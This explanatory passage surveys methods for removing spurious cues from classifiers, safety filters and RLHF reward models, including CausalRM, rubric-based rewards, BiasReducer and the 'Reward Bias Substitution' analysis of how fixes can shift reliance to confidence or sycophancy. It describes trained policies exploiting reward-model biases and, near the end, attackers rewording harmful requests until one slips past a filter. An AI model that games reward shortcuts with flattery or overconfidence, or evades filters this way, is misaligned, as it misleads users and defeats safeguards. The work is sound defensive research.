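### Why the best method changes with the task

The table compares BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. Each MNLI group combines one of the three labels with the presence or absence of negation.

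| Method | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 62.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Training the whole network on balanced groups | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Erasing the cues from the representation | 65.4% | 35.2% |

Retraining the last layer was the best method for CivilComments but among the worst for MNLI. It can only recombine what the frozen network already represents. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that BERT separates toxic from harmless comments well, and that identity terms are concentrated in toxic ones, so a new last layer can correct the imbalance. In MNLI, the shortcuts are patterns of wording spread across three labels, and separating them from the meaning may require changes throughout the network. Product of experts makes such changes, and it raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% on HANS, which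 tests reliance on shared words. Retraining RoBERTa's last layer on MNLI hardly changed its worst-group accuracy, which also fits this explanation, since RoBERTa's pretraining probably gave it better features to recombine.

The results for erasing cues fit Joshi and colleagues' distinction between irrelevant and necessary features. Negation and shared words are often needed to judge a sentence pair, and erasing them lowered BERT's average accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. Identity terms are less often needed to judge a comment.

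The worst group in MNLI has only 87 test examples, so small differences in that column mean little, but the drops to 37.9% and 35.2% are too large to be sampling noise. A developer should consider whether the model already represents the right features before choosing last-layer retraining, and whether the task needs the cue before erasing it.

### Splitting a reward model's representation

Reward models have too many possible cues to balance one by one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CausalRM, a model designed to separate good reasons from shortcuts without listing either. CausalRM divides a language model's representation of a prompt and response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and uses only the causal part to compute the reward.

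The training objective also includes a term that limits how much information the causal part can carry. Another term requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation, so that neither becomes empty. An additional network learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the rest of the model learns to make those predictions fail.

Despite the names, this last term can push shortcuts out of the non-causal part. If annotators prefer longer answers, length predicts their preferences, so the objective removes information about length from that part. The reconstruction term then encourages the model to keep length in the causal part, which determines the reward. By contrast, the extra network in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial model predicts a variable that the researchers chose. CausalRM isn't given this information about the graph, so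 in effect it treats whatever predicts preferences as a cause. Only the limit on information discourages shortcuts, and it can't distinguish a shortcut from a good reason that predicts preferences equally well.

The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. The length test grouped preferred answers to mathematics problems by length and compared the average reward in each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while other models' scores varied much more and tended to fall as answers grew longer. However, the test didn't lengthen an answer while keeping its content fixed. It also compared scores across different problems, and preference data don't determine how those scores should compare. Finally, a model whose scores all lie close together would show little variation even if it relied on length.

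To test what they call sycophantic bias, the researchers added the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which Liu and colleagues had also used, to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. This test measures reliance on a stock phrase, not whether a model rewards agreement with the user. The table shows accuracy on the test set from the same source as the training data.

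| Reward model | Trained without the added phrase | Trained and tested with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| InfoRM, which limits information but doesn't split it | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

CausalRM was least affected by the phrase, but InfoRM achieved about three quarters of the same improvement. This suggests that limiting information accounted for most of the improvement. It isn't obvious why the limit would remove the phrase, which was a useful predictor. In training pairs where only one response had the phrase, that response was preferred about 94% of the time.

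CausalRM also improved the language models trained on its scores. On mathematics problems from new sources, a model trained with CausalRM reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for one trained with an ordinary reward model.

### Rewards built from a rubric

Another approach is to restrict what the reward can depend on. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act. They used 89 of the items in their experiments. A language model scores each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers estimated the weights from a language model's rankings of responses.

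Because each weight belongs to a named behaviour, a developer can see some biases and correct them. When the rankings came from the model Gemma, the item for sycophancy received a positive weight, although the document discourages sycophancy. The researchers replaced this reward with penalties of different strengths and trained new models. They then asked each model to rate a text after the user said they liked it, and again after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties reduced the gap between the two ratings, including for kinds of text that weren't in the training data. Some gap remained, partly because the scores for sycophancy contain errors.

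A rubric can also block a bias that nobody has noticed. In another experiment, models recommended one of two jobs to a person whose name and pronouns suggested a gender. The researchers changed some choices in the preference data to favour the stereotypical job. As they changed more choices, models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotypical advice, and the bias spread to film recommendations. Models trained with rubric-based rewards changed little.

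The rubric records whether a response treats people differently because of gender, but not which gender benefits, so no weight on that item can encode a preference for recommending nursing to women. The reward model could still learn the stereotype through other items if they were correlated with it, though this had little effect here.

These experiments used the rewards to select responses for further training, which is a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning. A language model trained to maximise its rubric score might find behaviours that the rubric doesn't cover but that still score well.

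### Learning how each kind of text is written

Li and colleagues tested generative classifiers, which choose the label that better explains the text, as Lek and colleagues' guard model does. They trained a small language model on CivilComments with a marker for the label at the start of each comment. To classify a new comment, they put each marker in front of it in turn and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the comment's words.

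The generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for the best ordinary classifier and 35.7% for an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and number of parameters. But average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Only about 11% of comments in this dataset are toxic, so a useless filter that flagged nothing would be right about 89% of the time. The comparison shows how many extra mistakes the generative classifier makes on common comments.

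A generative classifier has to predict every word of every comment, so it can keep learning from examples that fit a shortcut. Li and colleagues measured how strongly individual examples affected the model's parameters during training. The effect of examples that fit the shortcut soon almost vanished in the ordinary classifier, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, but not in the generative one.

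Even so, a generative classifier can still use shortcuts, because it learns how often each cue appears with each label. With perfect models and unlimited data, applying Bayes' rule would give the same predictions as an ordinary classifier. Its advantage comes from how it learns with limited data, and depends on the task. On artificial data, generative classifiers did better when the intended feature was very consistent but worse when it was noisy. Judgments of harm are often noisy, so generative classifiers may not be ideal for moderation. They also need one pass through the model per label to classify a text.

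### What each method needs and what happens with biased labels

These methods require different knowledge of the causal graph. The last column assumes that annotators make the same mistake throughout the training data, such as reading friendly AAE posts as toxic.

| Method | What the developer has to supply | Effect on the annotators' mistake |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Environments where shortcuts vary but the link from causes to label doesn't | The model can learn it as an invariant |
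| Reweighting and last-layer retraining | The cue, recorded for each example | Mislabelled posts can gain weight |
| Product of experts | The cue | Can reduce an average penalty on a dialect, but not mistakes about particular words |
| CausalRM | Nothing about the graph | The mistake predicts preferences, so it counts as causal |
| Rubric-based rewards | The legitimate reasons for preferring a response | Can help if the rubric exposes the mistake or can't express it |
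| Generative classifiers | Nothing about the graph | The model learns how mislabelled posts are written |

Reweighting can make label bias worse. In the earlier example with 1,000 posts in each dialect, annotators labelled 280 posts in dialect A toxic, but 180 of those were harmless. These wrongly labelled posts make up 18% of the dialect's posts. If the developer gives the toxic and harmless labels equal total weight within each dialect, the wrongly labelled posts' share of the weight rises to 32% in dialect A, and from 4.5% to 16% in dialect B.

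IRM could help if the annotators differed between environments. For example, if fluent AAE speakers labelled one set of posts and other people labelled another, dialect would predict the label less well in the first set, and IRM would discourage the filter from using dialect. But the correct filter wouldn't be exactly invariant either, because harmless posts would be labelled toxic more often in the second set. It would be simpler to train on the fluent speakers' labels or use them to correct the other labels.

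A rubric moves part of the problem from the preference labels to the scores. If the language model that scores responses for hostility is biased against AAE, as most of the models in Törnberg's experiment were, a rubric-based reward could penalise the dialect even if the preference labels were fair. Fluent speakers would need to check the scores for individual items, as they would the labels for a safety filter.

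## How can one tell that a shortcut was removed and not replaced?

Most of the tests in the last two sections checked whether a model had stopped using a particular cue. A model can pass such a test and still rely on a different cue that nobody checked. *Reward Bias Substitution* studies this problem in reward models. If a developer corrects a reward model's preference for long answers, a language model trained on the corrected scores may write shorter answers but become overconfident.

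### The audit data and the trained model's answers

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed collection of prompts and responses, such as a benchmark, whose distribution is called the audit distribution. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward model scores responses written by the language model being trained, called the policy. The distribution of these responses changes as training favours whatever scores highly.

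Training usually also includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal result gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further.

To measure how much the scores depend on features such as length and confidence, one can fit the scores on the audit data with a weighted sum of those features. A feature's weight in the best fit is the reward model's linear reliance on it. A single-feature mitigation is any change that brings one of these weights closer to zero. The simplest kind subtracts the feature's contribution:

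new score = old score − (reliance on length) × length.

On the audit data, this makes the reliance on length exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. A developer who then checks for length bias on the same data will always find that the correction worked, whatever happens in training.

### Six possible outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original scores with one trained on the corrected scores. It compares the policies on true reward, which is the quality the developer wants, and on the average level of every other spurious feature.

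| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong, or because the feature was partly a good reason to prefer a response. Trying weaker corrections helps tell these causes apart. If a weaker correction raises the true reward, the original was too strong.

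The right-hand column also includes improvements. If correcting for length also made a policy less sycophantic, that change would fall under contamination or substitution in the table, so developers should report the direction of each change.

### An example with length and confidence

Suppose that every answer has a length, a level of stated confidence and an accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Users care only about accuracy, but the reward is

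1 × length + 0.5 × confidence + 1 × accuracy.

In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of −0.4 with confidence, because caveats make answers longer, and of 0.2 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. All three are normally distributed, and β is 1.

Training then raises the average of each feature by its own weight, plus the weight of each other feature times the correlation between the two. Average confidence rises by 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.1. If the developer removes length from the reward, average confidence rises by 0.5 instead.

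| Average after training | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Length removed from the reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The correction worked for length, but the policy became more confident and less accurate, which is harmful substitution. The reward model's reliance on confidence stayed at 0.5. Confidence rose because the correction removed the reward for length, which had encouraged caveats. In general, removing a reliance of a on length changes confidence by −ρa/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers.

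### Why no score on the audit data is enough

The main theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection can look identical on the audit data. Ranking accuracy, the correlation between length and reward, and any other score calculated from the audit texts can be the same in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true reward of each text.

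The example shows why. Keep the reward model, the correction and the audit data the same, and change only the starting model:

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
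| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

The audit texts and their scores are the same in all four rows, so no calculation on them can distinguish the rows. The outcome depends on how features correlate in the starting model's answers, and a benchmark made from other models' answers doesn't contain this information. A developer who sampled answers from the starting model could measure these correlations and, in this simple case, predict the outcome.

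Benchmarks that only check which response scores higher also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all the rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving β. In the example, the policy trained on the corrected reward would then gain 1.0 in confidence instead of 0.5. Corrections often change the scale, so part of a change in behaviour may come from the scale alone.

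These problems also occur in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 comparison in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

### What a developer has to measure

A second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and every other spurious feature in the answers of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the six outcomes, which use these same quantities, but developers can use it to decide what evidence to collect.

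The paper recommends testing a correction with best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning, starting from at least two different language models. Researchers should report at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with correctness and the scale of the scores before and after the correction.

The condition requires a list of spurious features, which a causal graph can help supply. Even a perfect result would show only that the bias hadn't moved to a feature on the list.

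### A length penalty that raised confidence

To test whether substitution happens in real training, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on scores from a leading Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response, and trained four policies at each λ of 0, 4 and 8.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
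| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

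The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 0.04, and shorter answers may have left out reasoning that helped the model find the right answer. The experiment also used a fixed penalty without first measuring how much the reward model relied on length. Skywork's developers had already curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, so the strongest penalty may have been much larger than any bias that remained.

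### Other biases in current reward models

A policy can exploit other biases only if the reward model has them. Besides the length bias discussed earlier, Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models for several others.

All five models scored a direct wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers reduced the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average. Training a policy on these scores could therefore lead it to drop its caveats even without a length penalty.

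The reward models were also sycophantic. On questions that each model could answer correctly, the models favoured a wrong answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases when a user suggested it. They were also sensitive to the order of answer options, and their scores correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models.

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues look for a direction in the reward model's internal representation. For length, they subtract the average representation of concise correct answers from that of wordy correct answers. They then remove the part of each representation that lies along this direction:

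h_new = h − (p · h)p,

where h is the representation and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. This reduced the biases for length and hedging, and for answer order in some models. It didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other costs. Agreement is a poor target for removal because it is often a sign of a correct answer.

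Correcting length, hedging and answer order together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. This suggests that the corrections did little damage to the models' general judgement, but benchmark accuracy can't rule out that the models replaced these shortcuts with others.

### Testing published corrections

*Reward Bias Substitution* re-examined this method and a 2025 calibration method by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models.

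That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt. After the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five models ended up favouring longer answers. Pooling can hide these effects because some prompts call for longer answers than others.

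The calibration had mixed effects on the selected answers. The length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points for one model. A developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would have called all of these successes.

The method that removes a direction did better when Fein and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers. The average strength of the correlation among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval, and the adjusted win rate rose for four of the five models. On mathematics problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. These tests used selected answers, as the condition requires, but they don't show whether the answers became more confident or more sycophantic.

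The same gap runs through the literature. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning:

| What the evidence shows | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but without the necessary data on other features | 12 |
| No measurement of how the policy's true reward changed | 13 |

None of the 30 gave enough evidence to establish that a mitigation had worked, and none measured confidence in the policy's answers. The first row includes Fein and colleagues' work, although their method raised the true reward with four of the five reward models. Three of the survey's researchers, Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and Mykel Kochenderfer, helped design that method.

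The corrections may still have worked, even though this evidence is missing. RRM, for example, produced a chatbot that won slightly more often with much shorter answers. Those are improvements, but they don't show whether the chatbot also became more confident.

### Does BiasReducer meet the condition?

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method that corrects biases in seven attributes at once: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The method changes only the reward model's last layer.

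The method first learns to detect each attribute from measured differences between responses and, for most attributes, from responses rewritten to increase or decrease it. It then finds the direction in the representation that varies with the attribute and reduces the last layer's dependence on that direction. It sets the strength of each edit to change the scores as much as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, BiasReducer uses the responses and their scores, but not people's preferences between them, to pick the attributes that seem to matter most.

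The table shows average accuracy across five reward models on three benchmarks designed to expose biases.

| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Further training with RRM's method | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

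The large gain on Arena-StyleConflict doesn't show whether the preference for length was removed or reversed. In every pair, people preferred the shorter response, and the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would therefore score 100%.

BiasReducer can reverse a preference because it allows edits with a strength above 1. An edit of strength λ multiplies the covariance between the reward and the detected attribute by 1 − λ, so a strength of 1 removes the covariance, and a strength of 1.5 reverses its sign and halves its size. For one small Skywork model, a length edit of strength 1 raised accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict by 4.0 points, while the stronger edit that BiasReducer selected raised it by 16.4 points. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from a new preference for short responses.

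Training provides the better evidence. The researchers trained two language models on the scores of the same reward model, one with BiasReducer's edits and one without, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged their answers to 100 new prompts.

| Language model | Training | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessarily wordy | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
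| | Edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The study by Liu and colleagues comes close to meeting the condition. They compared policies trained on the original scores with policies trained on the edited ones, used two starting models, and measured quality along with length, verbosity and sycophancy. Quality rose for one model and stayed the same for the other, while verbosity and sycophancy fell for both.

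The researchers asked Claude to judge whether each answer was more confident than its reasoning justified, but the results don't include confidence. This is the most important omission because confidence rose in the length-penalty experiment. The results also leave out formatting and emojis. The sycophancy figures rest on only a few answers, and a judge's overall rating may miss factual errors that a trivia test would catch. The evidence for BiasReducer is better than for most corrections, but it doesn't yet rule out that another shortcut replaced the one it removed.

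### What carries over to safety filters

None of these three studies tested a safety filter. The theory applies directly if a developer uses a guard model's scores as rewards to train a chatbot. But most filters only block or allow texts, and no policy learns to raise their scores.

A filter can still replace one shortcut with another when a developer retrains it. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research on image classifiers in which suppressing one shortcut made the model rely more on others. A simple calculation shows how this could happen in moderation. Suppose a linear filter's score is

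0.4 × slurs + 0.2 × dialect,

where both cues are measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of 0.5. If the developer hides slurs from the filter and refits it to the same labels by least squares, the weight on dialect becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The filter no longer reacts to slurs, but it relies twice as much on dialect.

An ordinary test can detect this kind of substitution if the test posts resemble those on the platform. The developer can edit the suspected cues one at a time and compare how the old and new filters respond. This works as long as people don't change what they write in response to the filter.

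If a fix replaces one shortcut with another, some attackers will find the new one. They can reword a harmful request until one version gets past the filter, much like best-of-N sampling. If the filter misses 5% of harmful prompts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Attempts by the same person are rarely independent, but people also learn from failures. For example, after a developer fixes the refusal shortcut in a guard model, attackers may find that an academic tone works just as well.

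Harmless users may adapt too. If a filter keeps blocking friendly posts in African American English, some speakers may switch to standard English or leave the platform. The filter's false positive rate would then fall even though the filter had not improved, and the people it had treated unfairly would be worse off. A developer should therefore keep testing the filter on posts written before it was introduced.

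To apply the condition to a filter, a developer could give similar groups of testers the same number of attempts against the old and new versions, then count the harmful requests that got through and record which cues they shared. A lower count for the new version would be a success, but if most of the remaining failures shared a new cue, that cue would be the next one to fix.

### Predicting where reliance will move

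A causal graph with several correlated cues can suggest where to look before a correction is made. Long answers have several causes:

```
repetition → length
caveats    → length
caveats    → stated confidence
detail     → length
detail     → accuracy
```

A language model can shorten its answers by cutting repetition, caveats or detail. The developer wants it to cut repetition. Cutting caveats raises stated confidence, and cutting detail may lower accuracy. Both side effects match the results of the length-penalty experiment.

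The experiment found no significant change in sycophancy under a length penalty, although data in *Reward Bias Substitution* gave reason to predict an increase. The paper examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. The experiment measured how often the model's answers flipped, which may be a different kind of sycophancy, or the effect may have been too small to detect.

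The direction of a forecast also depends on how the developer makes the correction. In the filter example, retraining without slurs increased reliance on dialect because the two cues were positively correlated. In the reward example, subtracting length from the score increased confidence because length and confidence were negatively correlated. With a positive correlation, the same subtraction would have lowered confidence. The developer can't predict the direction from a graph that shows only which cues share a cause, and also has to measure the correlations in the training data when retraining a classifier, or in the starting model's answers when training a policy.

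For guard models, the graph of refusals gives a forecast that researchers could test now. The model that wrote a response influences its refusal language, tone and formatting. Suppose a developer adds harmful responses with refusals to the training data, all written by the same unaligned models as before. Refusal language would become a weaker cue, but tone and formatting would still reveal the source. If the forecast is right, the retrained guard should react more strongly than the old one when somebody rewrites a harmful response in the tone of an aligned model.
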